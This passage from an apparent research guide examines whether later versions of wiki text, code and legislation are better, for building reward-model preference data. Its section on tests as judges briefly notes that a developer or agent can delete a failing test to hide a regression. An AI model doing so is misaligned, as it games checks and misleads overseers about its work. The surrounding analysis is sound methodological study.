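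To estimate how power affects which text survives, a builder needs a change in who can revert or block other people. Croatian Wikipedia may offer one, because many of its administrators were removed by 2020. If editors repeatedly tried to add a wording before the removals and it lasted only afterwards, the earlier reverts are poor evidence against the wording.

Promotions to administrator happen more often, and on every large wiki. If an editor's work survives much longer in the month after their promotion, a sudden improvement in their writing is probably not the reason. New administrators may also switch to different pages, so the comparison should cover similar edits to the same articles before and after the promotion.

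## Code: regressions, failed fixes and reverted commits

Deciding whether a Wikipedia edit improved an article takes outside readers, who may disagree. With code, researchers can also run both versions and see which one works. A regression occurs when something that worked in an older version is faulty in a newer one, so the newer version is clearly worse in at least one respect. Repositories contain many regressions, but their histories mark only some of them, often months or years later.

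### How often developers revert commits

Shimagaki, Kamei and colleagues (2016), in *Why are Commits Being Reverted?*, found that 1–5% of commits in two commercial and four open-source systems were reverted, after a median of 1 to 35 days depending on the system. Yan, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing and identifying reverted commits*, found that 2.5% of commits in ten open-source Java projects were reverted (3,171 of 125,241). Both results are below the rate of about 6% for Wikimedia's wikis, perhaps because many projects review code before they accept it.

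Searching for identical versions works less well for code than for wikis. Git's revert command undoes one commit but keeps everything that other developers have added since, so the result may not match any earlier version of the repository.

Yan and colleagues therefore combined two methods. They searched for the standard message Git writes, which includes the ID of the undone commit. They also compared the changes to each file, and counted a revert if a later commit removed exactly the lines an earlier commit had inserted and restored the lines that the earlier commit had removed. The comparison caught a commit in the Hadoop project whose author had written only that it undid "the previous trunk merge".

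Developers sometimes revert code that was not faulty. Shimagaki and colleagues identified 13 common reasons for reverting commits and concluded that better communication within teams could have prevented many reverts. Some reverted commits were temporary workarounds, and others added features that turned out to be unnecessary. In the Java projects, a bug-tracing tool linked only 39% of the reverted commits to a defect, though such tools make many mistakes.

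Information about the developer, such as how many commits they had made before, also predicted reverts better than information about the change or its message did. As with newcomers to Wikipedia, this could reflect skill or trust.

*ReDef* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep only the reverts that point to a real fault. It started with 6,257 reverted commits from 22 C and C++ projects, each changing a single function. GPT-4o read the commit messages and both versions of the function three times, and each time classified the commit as a failed fix, a new bug or something else. A commit stayed in the dataset only if none of the three answers was "something else". This removed about half of the commits, mostly because the developers had not explained the revert clearly enough.

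Of the 3,164 remaining commits, 1,270 were failed or incomplete fixes. In those cases the restored version still has the original bug. It may be better than the failed fix, so a preference pair that ranks it higher can be correct, but it should not be labeled good in a dataset that rates each version on its own.

### Why revert rates understate the number of bad changes

Developers usually repair a faulty commit with another commit instead of reverting it. Nam and colleagues counted about 430,000 reverts among 3.37 million commits related to fixes, or 13%. Reverting becomes harder once other code depends on the commit.

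Revert rates also depend on how long researchers wait. Some reverts come more than two years after the original commit, so a rate that includes last month's commits will be too low. Yan and colleagues left out the final three months of commits for this reason, but their count still misses the slowest reverts. Revert rates also leave out rejected proposals.

Within Linux, the revert rate varied by type of fix. Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction*, found that developers had explicitly reverted 2.81% of fixes for reported bugs, after a median of 60 days. The rate was 0.27% for fixes prompted by bug-finding tools and 0.32% for fixes that a tool had generated from a pattern.

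The tool-supported fixes weren't necessarily ten times better, since the 0.27% represents only about two patches. Nearly half of the fixes prompted by bug-finding tools were also in experimental code that was not yet part of the running kernel, compared with about 1% of the fixes for reported bugs. Fewer people use experimental code, so fewer would notice a bad change there.

### Fixes that fail or need a second commit

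A commit message such as "fix crash on startup" doesn't guarantee that the new version is better, because many fixes don't work. Yin and colleagues (2011), in *How Do Fixes Become Bugs?*, examined fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system. Between 14.8% and 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and affected users. Among fixes for concurrency bugs, which depend on the timing of tasks that run at once, 39% were incorrect. Developers who had never worked on the files before wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes.

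A fix can also be correct but incomplete. *Quick remedy commits and their impact on mining software repositories* (Wen, Nagy and colleagues, 2021) cites an earlier finding that 22–33% of bugs need more than one fix.

Researchers studying how developers repair what they have just committed searched 1,497 Java projects for commits made within five minutes of the same developer's previous commit, with a message that mentioned it. Of the 500 they read, 458 repaired or improved the previous commit. In one case, a developer changed how a class handled a variable, missed one place, and corrected it two minutes later with the message "Forgot 1 refactoring of 'language' in previous commit".

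For a dataset, it's usually best to merge each such pair of commits and compare the version before the first with the version after the second. Otherwise a half-finished version counts as an improvement on the working version before it. The search by Wen and colleagues finds a quick repair only if the developer mentions the mistake, so the number of quick repairs is probably much higher than the 1,577 candidates it returned.

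Even a successful fix can make code more complex. *What really changes when developers intend to improve their source code* (Trautsch, Erbel and colleagues, 2021) used commit messages to classify 125,482 commits from 54 Java projects. Commits meant to tidy the code improved most measures of its structure, while bug fixes tended to make it larger and more complex. A reward model with a single score has to weigh correctness against simplicity, and the order of the commits doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

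### Tracing a bug to the commit that caused it

Since most bad commits have no revert, researchers often work backward from the fix. The standard method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug.
2. List the existing lines that the fix changed or deleted.
3. For each line, find the last earlier commit that modified it.
4. Label that commit as a cause of the bug.

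The method attributes a fault to whoever last modified the faulty line, but that person may only have renamed a variable or moved the line.

SZZ also goes wrong with "tangled" commits, which mix unrelated changes. Suppose a commit corrects a tax rate on one line and renames a variable on nine others. If each of the ten lines was last modified by a different commit, SZZ labels all ten commits as causes, though at least nine had nothing to do with the tax rate.

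The commit that introduced the bug may be tangled too. For example, it may have added a useful search function and also broken the login page. Even if SZZ identifies that commit correctly, the label on a pair built from it will be misleading, because it marks the version without the search function as better overall. Splitting commits by file or function reduces this problem. Nam and colleagues avoided most of it by using only commits that changed one function.

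SZZ cannot trace a fix that only adds lines, such as a missing check, because there are no old lines to look up. Nam and colleagues cite a study of Linux in which SZZ could not trace 17% of the bug-fixing commits, and another study in which only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as causes were correct. When Linux developers fix a bug, they often name the commit that caused it, and those labels are a better choice than SZZ where they exist.

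### Two cases where the older release was safer

OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, accidentally introduced the Heartbleed bug in March 2012, when version 1.0.1 added a "heartbeat" feature. One computer sends a short message and states its length, and the other sends the same message back to show that the connection is still open. The code did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

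The bug became public in April 2014, when the developers released a fix. The older 1.0.0 and 0.9.8 series lacked the heartbeat feature, so servers that had never upgraded were not vulnerable to the bug.

For those two years, every form of the assumption that later code is better favored the vulnerable code, because it was newer than the code it replaced, was in the latest release, and had survived many later commits. A dataset built in 2013 would have contained no sign of a problem. Most bugs are less serious, but any recent history will contain some that nobody has found yet.

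The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems, was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing in 2021, did useful work and became a maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with hidden code that, on some systems, let an attacker run commands through SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote server. Version 5.6.1, released in March, improved the attack with changes meant to remove errors that the backdoor was causing.

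Andres Freund, a software engineer, discovered the backdoor at the end of March after noticing that SSH logins took about half a second too long. Several Linux distributions then went back to the older 5.4 series.

A system that scores authors by how long their work lasts would probably have rated Jia Tan highly, since Jia Tan's earlier commits were mostly useful. The Git history also contained only part of the attack. The harmful program was in the repository, disguised as test data, but part of the script that activated it was only in the packaged releases. Someone could have read every source code change in Git without seeing how the backdoor was activated.

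### AI agents that keep revising the same code

Models did well on Python files in DELEGATE-52, but the benchmark only tested whether they could make a change and undo it. Maintaining a program means adding new behavior without breaking what already works, often for months.

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 tasks from real Python repositories. Each task starts at one commit, and the goal is to match the behavior of a later one, on average 71 commits and 233 days away. One AI agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, another changes the code, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

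The models tested came from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, GLM, MiniMax and Doubao families. Most of them broke at least one working test in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two models, both Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half of the tasks. However, the instructions barred the agents from running the tests themselves. A developer's agent can normally run them, so it may catch more of its own mistakes. The results date from March 2026, and newer models scored higher than older ones from the same company.

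An agent that breaks something also makes its own later work harder. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same task twice, starting once from code by human developers and once from the agent's own earlier changes. They used five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731. The last two columns show how often an agent completed the new task with all earlier tests passing.

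| State of the agent's own earlier code | Tasks | Starting from developers' code | Starting from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

The 1.9% is low partly because agents also had to repair old failures they hadn't been told about. But even counting only the new task, agents that started from their own failing code succeeded 7.6 percentage points less often. Agents whose earlier code passed all the tests had no measurable disadvantage. So when choosing training pairs, it seems more informative to know whether an agent's version passes the earlier tests than to know that an agent wrote it.

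Passing tests does not keep code tidy, though. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write a program from scratch and then extend it several times as the requirements grow. It tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, GPT 5.2 Codex to GPT 5.5, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the 196 stages, and no model completed any of the 36 programs without a failure.

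They also measured "structural erosion", the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = C × √L

Here C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and four functions with 5 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each. Erosion is therefore 160 / 240, or 67%.

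The agents' programs averaged 68%, compared with 34% for 473 human repositories. Erosion rose over time in 77% of the agents' runs and 53% of the human repositories. It is hard to compare how fast it rose, because one stage of the benchmark can add a major feature while a human commit may change a few lines. Still, the rise in erosion is a problem for anyone who labels an agent's latest version as its best.

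Security can also get worse with repeated edits. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026), GPT-4o refined code in 96 chains of revisions, and security declined in 28.6% of cases even when the instructions explicitly asked for more secure code. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) describes a similar pattern over ten rounds, in which models fixed obvious weaknesses but often added subtler ones. The code generally looked more sophisticated each time, which could mislead both human judges and reward models. GPT-4o is an old model, so the 28.6% figure may not hold for current ones.

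### How agents' changes fare after merging

Benchmarks leave out the human reviewers who decide what enters a real project. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) followed merged pull requests from five commercial agents for 90 days. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes within 30 days. The merge rates come from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026). All three studies used public pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and identify the product but not the model it was running.

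| Author | Merged | Revert within 90 days | Confirmed fix within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Humans | – | 11.5% | 2.3% |

Codex had the lowest revert rate but the highest rate of confirmed fixes, so ranking the agents by reverts alone would be misleading. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since people choose which agent to use for each one. Claude Code's figure for fixes represents only two of 63 pull requests.

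The revert rates are much higher than the usual 1–5% because Kraishan counted any commit with a revert-style message that touched the pull request's most-changed file. Some of those commits may have undone a different change to the same file. The comparison between authors is therefore more useful than the rates themselves.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked the links between fixes and earlier changes more carefully. They first collected later fixes that touched one of the same files, and found a candidate for 22.9% of the agents' pull requests. Human annotators and an AI judge then checked whether each candidate repaired the earlier change, and the rate fell to 4.5%. A dataset that treated every later fix to the same file as evidence against the earlier commit would mostly be wrong. Within the same repositories and period, the odds of a confirmed fix were 1.62 times as high for agents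 as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Agents look better when their code is judged by how long it survives. *Will It Survive?* (2026) followed 648,959 lines from 215 repositories and found that developers did not modify agents' lines sooner than human-written lines. When each pull request was counted equally, developers modified agents' lines at 83% of the rate for human-written lines.

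But the result depends on what counts as human code. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that including "vendored" code, which developers copy in from other projects, raises the share of human lines that somebody later modified from 30% to 50%. This is because about a third of the human lines are vendored, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. A survival score should exclude these files, because replacing an outdated copy of a library is weak evidence of how well anyone writes code.

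### Tests as a judge, and what they miss

A test runs part of a program and checks the result. Running the same tests on both versions of a pair gives evidence that does not depend on which version came later or who committed it. This evidence can favor the older version, which a label based on order never does.

Pan and colleagues required two kinds of result before they accepted a developer's commit as a valid task. At least one test of the new behavior had to fail before the commit and pass after it, and the tests that had passed before had to keep passing. The same rule works for labeling pairs:

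| Test results | Label |
|---|---|
| The new version passes a test that the old one failed, and breaks nothing | New version better on the tested behavior |
| The new version fails a test that the old one passed, and the test still applies | Regression, so the old version is better on that point |
| Some tests improve and others break | Mixed, for a person to decide |
| Both versions get the same results | No verdict from the tests |

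The case in the last row is common. Of the 300 commits in that study, 108 had no tests that could distinguish the old code from a correct new version, even though the researchers had looked for testable changes. They wrote new tests for these commits from the task description, without looking at the developer's solution.

This precaution matters because developers often change the tests in the same commit as the code. If a commit renames a function and updates the tests to match, the old version will fail all of them even though it works just as well. Tests from the new version tend to favor it, which brings back the assumption that later is better. A developer or an agent can also delete a failing test to hide a regression. But a project may change a feature on purpose, which makes the old test out of date. Running both the old and the new tests on both versions will reveal these cases,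 but someone still has to read them.

Old code may also fail because the environment it was written for no longer exists. Tufano, Palomba and colleagues, in *There and Back Again*, tried to compile 219,395 versions of 100 Java projects and found that, on average, only 38% of a project's versions still compiled. The main cause was trouble obtaining software that the code depended on, so many of the versions that failed probably worked when they were written. Recent versions were almost four times as likely to compile as early ones. If a dataset counts a failure to compile as a loss, newer versions will win for reasons unrelated to their quality. Pairs decided this way should have no label unless the original environment can be rebuilt.

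Tests also cover only what somebody thought to check. OpenSSL's heartbeat feature worked correctly when a message's stated length was accurate, so an ordinary test would have passed. Finding the bug required a message with a false length. Security tools that generate unusual inputs can help find such bugs, but a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils may stay inactive until it receives a particular key.

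Tests also don't measure readability. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT 5.5 to avoid wordy and overcomplicated code, average erosion fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages with every test passing also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Judged by tests alone, the original instructions were better. A developer maintaining the program for years might prefer the tidier code and fix the failures, so pairs meant to teach readability still need human judges.

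Having a model read the change is not yet a proven substitute for running the code. Nam and colleagues trained four models, CodeBERT, CodeT5+, UniXcoder and Qwen2.5, to predict which changes were defective. They then swapped the added and removed code in the test examples, which should turn many good changes into bad ones. The scores barely changed, so the models apparently relied on surface features instead of what the change did. Stronger models may do better, and the same swap is an easy way to check them.

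## Laws: what an amendment says about quality, bargaining and power

Legislators debate a bill and vote on it before it becomes law, but they cannot run it against a set of tests. When they adopt an amendment, the record shows only that the new wording had enough support at the time. The new wording may be clearer than the old, but it may also be a concession made to win a coalition partner's vote.

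Parliaments usually record who proposed each change and often how each member voted. These records help a dataset builder work out why a text changed, but not always whether it improved.

### What each stage of a bill records

In the UK Parliament, most government bills start in the House of Commons. A committee examines the bill clause by clause, and the whole House then considers further amendments at the report stage. The unelected House of Lords repeats both steps and can amend the bill again at third reading. Each House considers the other's changes, sometimes several times, until they agree on one text.

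Russell, Gover and colleagues, in *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, followed all 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills between 2005 and 2012.

| Stage | Proposed | Agreed | Rejected | Withdrawn or never decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | 1,200 | 160 | 65 | 975 |
| Commons report | 579 | 144 | 29 | 406 |
| Lords committee | 1,496 | 116 | 7 | 1,373 |
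| Lords report | 809 | 331 | 20 | 458 |
| Lords third reading | 79 | 51 | 5 | 23 |
| Commons on Lords' changes | 110 | 96 | 1 | 13 |
| Lords on Commons' changes | 88 | 66 | 8 | 14 |

Members rejected only 3% of the amendments and never reached a decision on 75%. If a builder treated every amendment missing from the final Act as rejected, most of those labels would be wrong.

In France, members of parliament must also give a reason for each amendment. *LaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier et al., 2024) reproduces a failed amendment in which six members proposed raising a tax-free allowance for people who cycle or share cars to work. They explained that this would encourage greener commuting, but didn't mention that the amendment also added a tax on tobacco. The French constitution bars members from reducing public revenue, so they routinely offset a tax break with a tobacco tax. The tobacco clause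 is therefore not evidence of what anyone thinks about smoking.

An amendment also doesn't show who could have blocked it, so a builder needs to know the chamber's rules. A UK government with a Commons majority can usually overturn changes it dislikes, and the Commons can override the Lords as a last resort. In the US House of Representatives, leaders can use special rules to limit the number and content of amendments, according to *Interbranch Warfare*. The Senate has no comparable tool, but *James Wallner's "Unprecedented"*, from LegBranch, describes how its majority leader can keep other amendments out by filling all the permitted slots with insubstantial ones. In both chambers, a popular alternative may never reach a vote.

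### Whose amendments become law

Ministers proposed 886 of the Westminster amendments, and Parliament agreed to 95% of them. Everyone else proposed 3,475. Parliament agreed to 125 of those but later overturned 99, so 26 lasted, less than 1% of the amendments they had proposed.

Russell and colleagues found that ordinary members had much more influence than these figures suggest. A member often proposes a change and withdraws it after a minister promises to think about it. The minister then introduces a government version. To trace this influence, the researchers grouped amendments with similar aims into 2,050 "strands". Of the 476 strands that contributed to a change in policy, 294 (62%) began with someone other than a minister.

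They also found that 69% of ministers' amendments had little policy substance, and that 60% of the rest followed pressure from other members. Applied to the 886 amendments, this gives roughly:

| Ministers' amendments | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Little policy substance | 611 | 69% |
| Substantive, after pressure from others | 165 | 19% |
| Substantive, without such pressure | 110 | 12% |

Most of the substantive changes were therefore concessions, even though a minister's name was on them. A system that scored authors by how long their text lasted would credit the minister and penalize the member who had the idea.

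The UK government lost 15 votes in the Lords on the bill that prepared UK law for leaving the European Union, according to the Institute for Government's *EU Withdrawal Bill*. It accepted one of those amendments and made concessions on eight others. A reader who assumed that the final Act improved on the Lords' wording would mistake a compromise for a correction of inferior text.

Some concessions never reach the bill, so its history would not show them. The Liberal Democrats' *Getting the job done* describes an amendment to give crime victims free access to court transcripts. According to the party, the government responded by promising to study whether AI transcription could be used in the criminal courts.

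Proposals with support from several parties also succeeded more often. In 2005–10, 20% of strands with cross-party support led to a change, compared with 7% of those with single-party support. In 2010–12, the figures were 33% and 20%. Proposals that appeal to several parties may be better, but they are also more likely to win a vote in the Lords, where no party had a majority. We can't separate these two explanations using the percentages alone.

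### Amendments proposed to probe, delay or embarrass

Russell and colleagues interviewed more than 120 people involved with the bills, and opposition members freely admitted they didn't want many of their amendments to pass. Some were "probing" amendments, which make a minister explain what a clause is for. One member said such an amendment might "make the bill make no sense" if it passed. Other amendments advertised a party's policies or forced the government to defend an unpopular policy.

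Members may also use amendments to control the timetable, proposing extra ones to fill committee sessions or to delay an important debate until more colleagues and journalists are present. These extra amendments are useful because members can withdraw them later. A dataset that pairs each withdrawn amendment with the bill's text would therefore include many proposals that even the members who proposed them did not prefer.

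Large numbers of amendments can delay a bill. Gesnouin and colleagues give obstruction as one reason the number is growing in France, where the 2024 budget drew about 5,400 amendments at its first reading. Their software found an existing match for about a sixth of these. Duplicates can come from a campaign to delay a bill or from several members sincerely wanting the same thing, so their number alone doesn't prove obstruction.

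People often disagree about which of the two they are seeing. In January 2026, the Lords debated amendments to a bill to legalize assisted dying in England and Wales. The government and the official opposition were both neutral on the bill. In a speech reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Arrangement of Business*, one peer defended most of the amendments as ways to protect the duty of care. A supporter of the bill could see the same amendments as an attempt to delay it until time ran out.

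### Coalition partners rewrite each other's bills

In a coalition government, one party's minister usually drafts a bill that the other party must also support. *Coalition Policymaking and Legislative Review* (Martin and Vanberg, 2005) models what happens next. Suppose the minister's party wants a policy at 0 on some scale, its partner wants 10, and they have agreed on 5. Amending the bill would take effort that the partner counts as a loss of 1 point.

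The minister could draft the bill at 4, and the partner would let it pass because amending it to gain one more point isn't worth the effort. But a minister who wants to impress the party's voters may draft it at 0, knowing that the partner will amend it to 5. In that case the draft was written partly for those voters, and the amendment restores the original deal. The change from 0 to 5 doesn't mean that anyone found a mistake.

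To test the model, Martin and Vanberg counted how many articles parliament changed, deleted or added in 336 German and Dutch government bills from the 1980s and early 1990s. Parliament left about 30% of the bills unchanged. The average bill had about eight articles and received about four changes.

A bill received about 30% more changes when the coalition partners' disagreement on the issue was one standard deviation larger. Disagreement between the minister and the opposition had no detectable effect. The analysis accounted for the bill's length, policy area and the number of committees that examined it, which matters because divisive bills might also be more complicated and so need more repairs. It therefore supports bargaining as a major cause of amendments, though it can't show why any particular amendment was made.

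Bills also received about 27% fewer changes when the minister had a junior minister from the partner party. Martin and Vanberg suggest that the junior minister helps settle disputes before the bill reaches parliament. A short revision history may therefore mean that the parties bargained in private.

### Evidence that scrutiny repairs bills

Some amendments have non-political reasons, and many may be simple repairs. Parliaments give lawyers, officials and opponents several chances to find gaps in a bill, and opponents have a particular incentive to look for them.

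The best numerical evidence here is that 69% of ministers' amendments had little policy substance. Governments also change their own bills very often. UK Parliament's *Government amendments* counts 3,892 such changes accepted by the Lords in a single session by late October 2000. But an amendment with little policy substance doesn't necessarily correct an error. If members insert a clause, for example, other amendments may have to renumber cross-references that were correct before the insertion.

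Individual cases are clearer. The Identity Cards Bill did not at first explicitly cover manufacturing false cards, and the Conservative opposition proposed an amendment adding this offence. Russell and colleagues list it among the few opposition proposals that led to a change within the Commons alone. Even someone who opposed identity cards could agree that the new version closed a gap.

Lawyers also have to review a bill again after the first House amends it. Ministers must state whether a bill is compatible with human rights law, and the UK government's *Guide to Making Legislation* (2025) requires a second statement that accounts for the amendments. This gives lawyers another chance to find legal problems, although the requirement alone doesn't show how many they find.

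Bargaining can also prevent a repair. The US Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered tax credits for health insurance bought on an exchange "established by the State", which seemed to exclude people using the federal exchange. The ambiguous phrase survived partly because reopening the text was politically risky. Democrats had lost the Senate seat they needed to overcome a filibuster, so the House passed the Senate's text as it stood. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the credits were available in every state.

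Few amendments fit only one category. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* notes that drafting can reflect power struggles, quality control and routine work at the same time. Judging a random sample of amendments is therefore more useful than applying a general rule. Legal drafters who don't know which version came first could judge which is clearer. People who know the policy could then judge separately whether its content changed.

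### Amendments meant to kill a bill

A "killer amendment" wins a majority but makes the whole bill fail. Suppose that, in a majority vote, a bill would beat the existing law and the amended bill would beat the original bill, but the existing law would beat the amended bill. The bill's opponents can then save the existing law by voting for an amendment they don't want.

The US school construction bill of 1956 is a well-known possible case. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed denying the money to states that disobeyed the Supreme Court's decisions against school segregation. The House adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192 but then rejected the bill by 224 to 194. On one reading, many southern Democrats would have supported the bill without the amendment, while some Republicans backed the amendment to sink the bill. Scholars still dispute this because the House never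 voted on the original version. Later evidence from party officials' advance counts of likely votes suggests the unamended bill would have passed.

Such cases seem to be rare. *"Killer" Amendments in Congress* (Wilkerson, 1999) examined 76 alleged killer amendments from two Congresses in the 1990s and found none that could be shown to have defeated its bill. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins) covered House votes from 1953 to 2004. Of 134 measures that failed on a recorded final vote, only 26 had earlier been amended by recorded vote. After checking voting patterns and accounts from the time, Finocchiaro and Jenkins judged at most five of the amendments to be likely killers, including Powell's.

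Killer amendments rarely defeat a bill, partly because the bill's supporters can see the danger and vote against an amendment they would otherwise like. Finocchiaro and Jenkins argue that the tactic works mainly on prominent issues such as race, where members can't easily explain such a vote to their constituents. But their method misses cases in which the threat of an amendment kept a bill from reaching the floor, so the rarity of successful killer amendments doesn't show how often the threat of one changes a bill.

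People also vote for the same text with different motives. Powell wanted desegregated schools, while some who voted with him may have wanted no bill at all. A reward model can't learn from the 225 votes how many people preferred the amended bill.

### Majority votes can lead to a text that everyone likes less

A legislature can make a bill worse for everyone even when all its members vote honestly. Suppose three voters rank four texts as follows:

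| Voter | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | w | y | z |
| 2 | z | x | w | y |
| 3 | y | z | x | w |

They start with x and consider one replacement at a time:

1. Voters 2 and 3 replace x with z.
2. Voters 1 and 3 replace z with y.
3. Voters 1 and 2 replace y with w.

Each replacement wins by two votes to one, but all three voters prefer x to w. If someone proposed x again, it would win unanimously and the cycle could start over. The revision history could look like an edit war, even though every change had majority support.

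The three adjacent pairs do not contradict one another, so a reward model can fit them by ranking w first and x last. Using vote shares instead of simple labels still ranks w above x. Each vote gives the newer text odds of 2 to 1, and under the Bradley–Terry model these odds multiply across the steps. The fitted odds that w beats x are therefore 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%, even though w would get no votes against x in a direct vote.

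This could not happen if voters were choosing only a tax rate and each preferred rates closer to their own favorite, because the middle voter's favorite would beat every other rate. Cycles become possible when a bill combines issues, such as how much tax to raise and how to divide the money among regions.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proves that such cycles can generally extend to almost every possible policy, so a chain of majority votes can lead from almost any policy to almost any other, including one that everyone likes less than the starting point. The theorem assumes that voters decide by majority on several dimensions of policy, that a small change in policy only slightly changes how much each voter likes it, and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Exceptions require very restrictive conditions.

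McKelvey concludes that the transitive closure of majority votes is not a useful way to make social choices. Taking this closure is the same operation as adding transitive preference pairs to a dataset. With enough votes, it could rank almost every version above almost every other version, and above itself.

The theorem shows that such a path exists, but not that a legislature will follow it. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) lists the conditions for steering votes this way. The person setting the agenda would have to know everyone's preferences and be free to propose any number of texts in any order. The voters would have to choose the text they preferred at each step without considering what would come next.

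Real legislatures often break these conditions. British and American legislatures normally vote on the existing law last, so any new text must beat it directly. If x is the existing law in the example, w would lose the final vote three to zero, and only z could replace x.

Voters who know the agenda can also avoid the trap by looking ahead. In the second vote, Voter 3 prefers y to z but can see that y would then lose to w, Voter 3's last choice. If Voter 3 supports z instead, z wins that vote and then beats w. The process ends with z, which two of the three voters prefer to x.

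Feld and colleagues also show that reaching extreme policies can take many votes. Each voter's favorite policy can be drawn as a point on a map, with voters preferring whichever text is closer to their point. A median line has no more than half the points on either side. The "yolk" is the smallest circle that touches every median line, and its center marks the middle of opinion.

One majority vote can therefore move a text at most two yolk radii farther from the center. If the radius is 1, moving a text from a distance of 3 to 23 takes at least ten votes. Moving toward the center is much easier, so a text is unlikely to drift far from the center in a legislature with a small yolk.

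Grofman, one of the three researchers, argues elsewhere that majority decisions are usually stable and that people seldom observe cycles. Shepsle and Weingast (2012), in *Why so much stability?*, distinguish cycles in what voters prefer from cycles in how they vote. Legislative rules can prevent cycles in voting without removing the cycles in preferences. A law may therefore last for decades even though a majority would prefer some other text that never reaches a vote.

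### What a reversal shows

A legislature's repeal of a law may not be enough to show that the law was a mistake. US Prohibition is an example. The Eighteenth Amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcoholic drinks from January 1920, and the Twenty-first Amendment ended the national ban in December 1933.

Learning was probably one cause of repeal, since Americans had seen years of smuggling, organized crime and evasion. Priorities had also changed, because the Depression made brewery jobs and alcohol taxes more attractive. Political power had shifted too, as Democrats won the 1932 elections on a platform that called for repeal. Congress asked specially elected state conventions to approve the change. This avoided the state legislatures, where supporters of Prohibition were thought to be stronger.

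The repeal protected states that wanted to stay dry, as Mississippi did until 1966, so it did not restore the old text either. Labeling the 1933 text as the better one in a preference pair would combine a judgment about Prohibition with a judgment about who should decide whether to ban alcohol.

Comparing how the same people voted each time can help separate the causes. Suppose a legislature of 100 members passes a law by 55 to 45 and later repeals it by 60 to 40. If the members are the same, at least 15 of them changed their votes, and their speeches may explain why. If elections replaced 15 supporters with opponents and nobody else switched, the repeal came from the new majority. But voters may have elected that majority because they learned something, and a comparison of members' votes alone could miss this.

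Learning is a much less likely explanation when the reversal comes within days. In May 2025, the Lords voted by more than two to one to amend the UK's Data (Use and Access) Bill so that AI companies would have to disclose their use of copyrighted material. The Commons removed the amendment two days later. The rule had never taken effect, so nobody could have learned from its results. The two houses voted differently because the government had a majority in the Commons but not in the Lords.

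The Commons' formal reason for rejecting the amendment was that it would cost public money. The Commons can reject a Lords amendment on that ground without giving any other reason, so the official explanation provided little evidence about whether disclosure was a good idea. The Lords backed reworded versions of the proposal before giving way in June.

### What to record before comparing two versions

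The following details make it easier to judge whether an amendment is evidence of quality:

| Detail | What to record | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Mover | Names and parties, plus earlier proposals with the same aim | Finds concessions introduced under a minister's name |
| Votes | Totals, individual votes, and whether parties told members how to vote | Separates broad support from party discipline |
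| Veto holders | Who could block the text or keep alternatives off the agenda | Shows when a text passed because of who controlled the process |
| Stated purpose | The mover's explanation and the reply in debate | Helps identify repairs, probing amendments and delays |
| Later corrections | Changes and repeals, with dates and reasons | Finds errors that the original vote missed |

Vote totals matter because without them a narrow win gets the same label as a unanimous one. Oxford University Press' *Web links* describes a December 2017 amendment that required Parliament to approve the final Brexit deal by statute. It passed by 309 votes to 305, so two members switching sides would have produced a tie. Eleven Conservatives voted against their own government, which suggests stronger personal conviction than a vote along party lines.

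A free vote, in which parties let members decide for themselves, is also better evidence of members' own judgment. Russell and colleagues give the example of England's ban on smoking in public places. The government had planned exemptions, but a Commons committee called for a complete ban, and members voted for it overwhelmingly once the government allowed a free vote.

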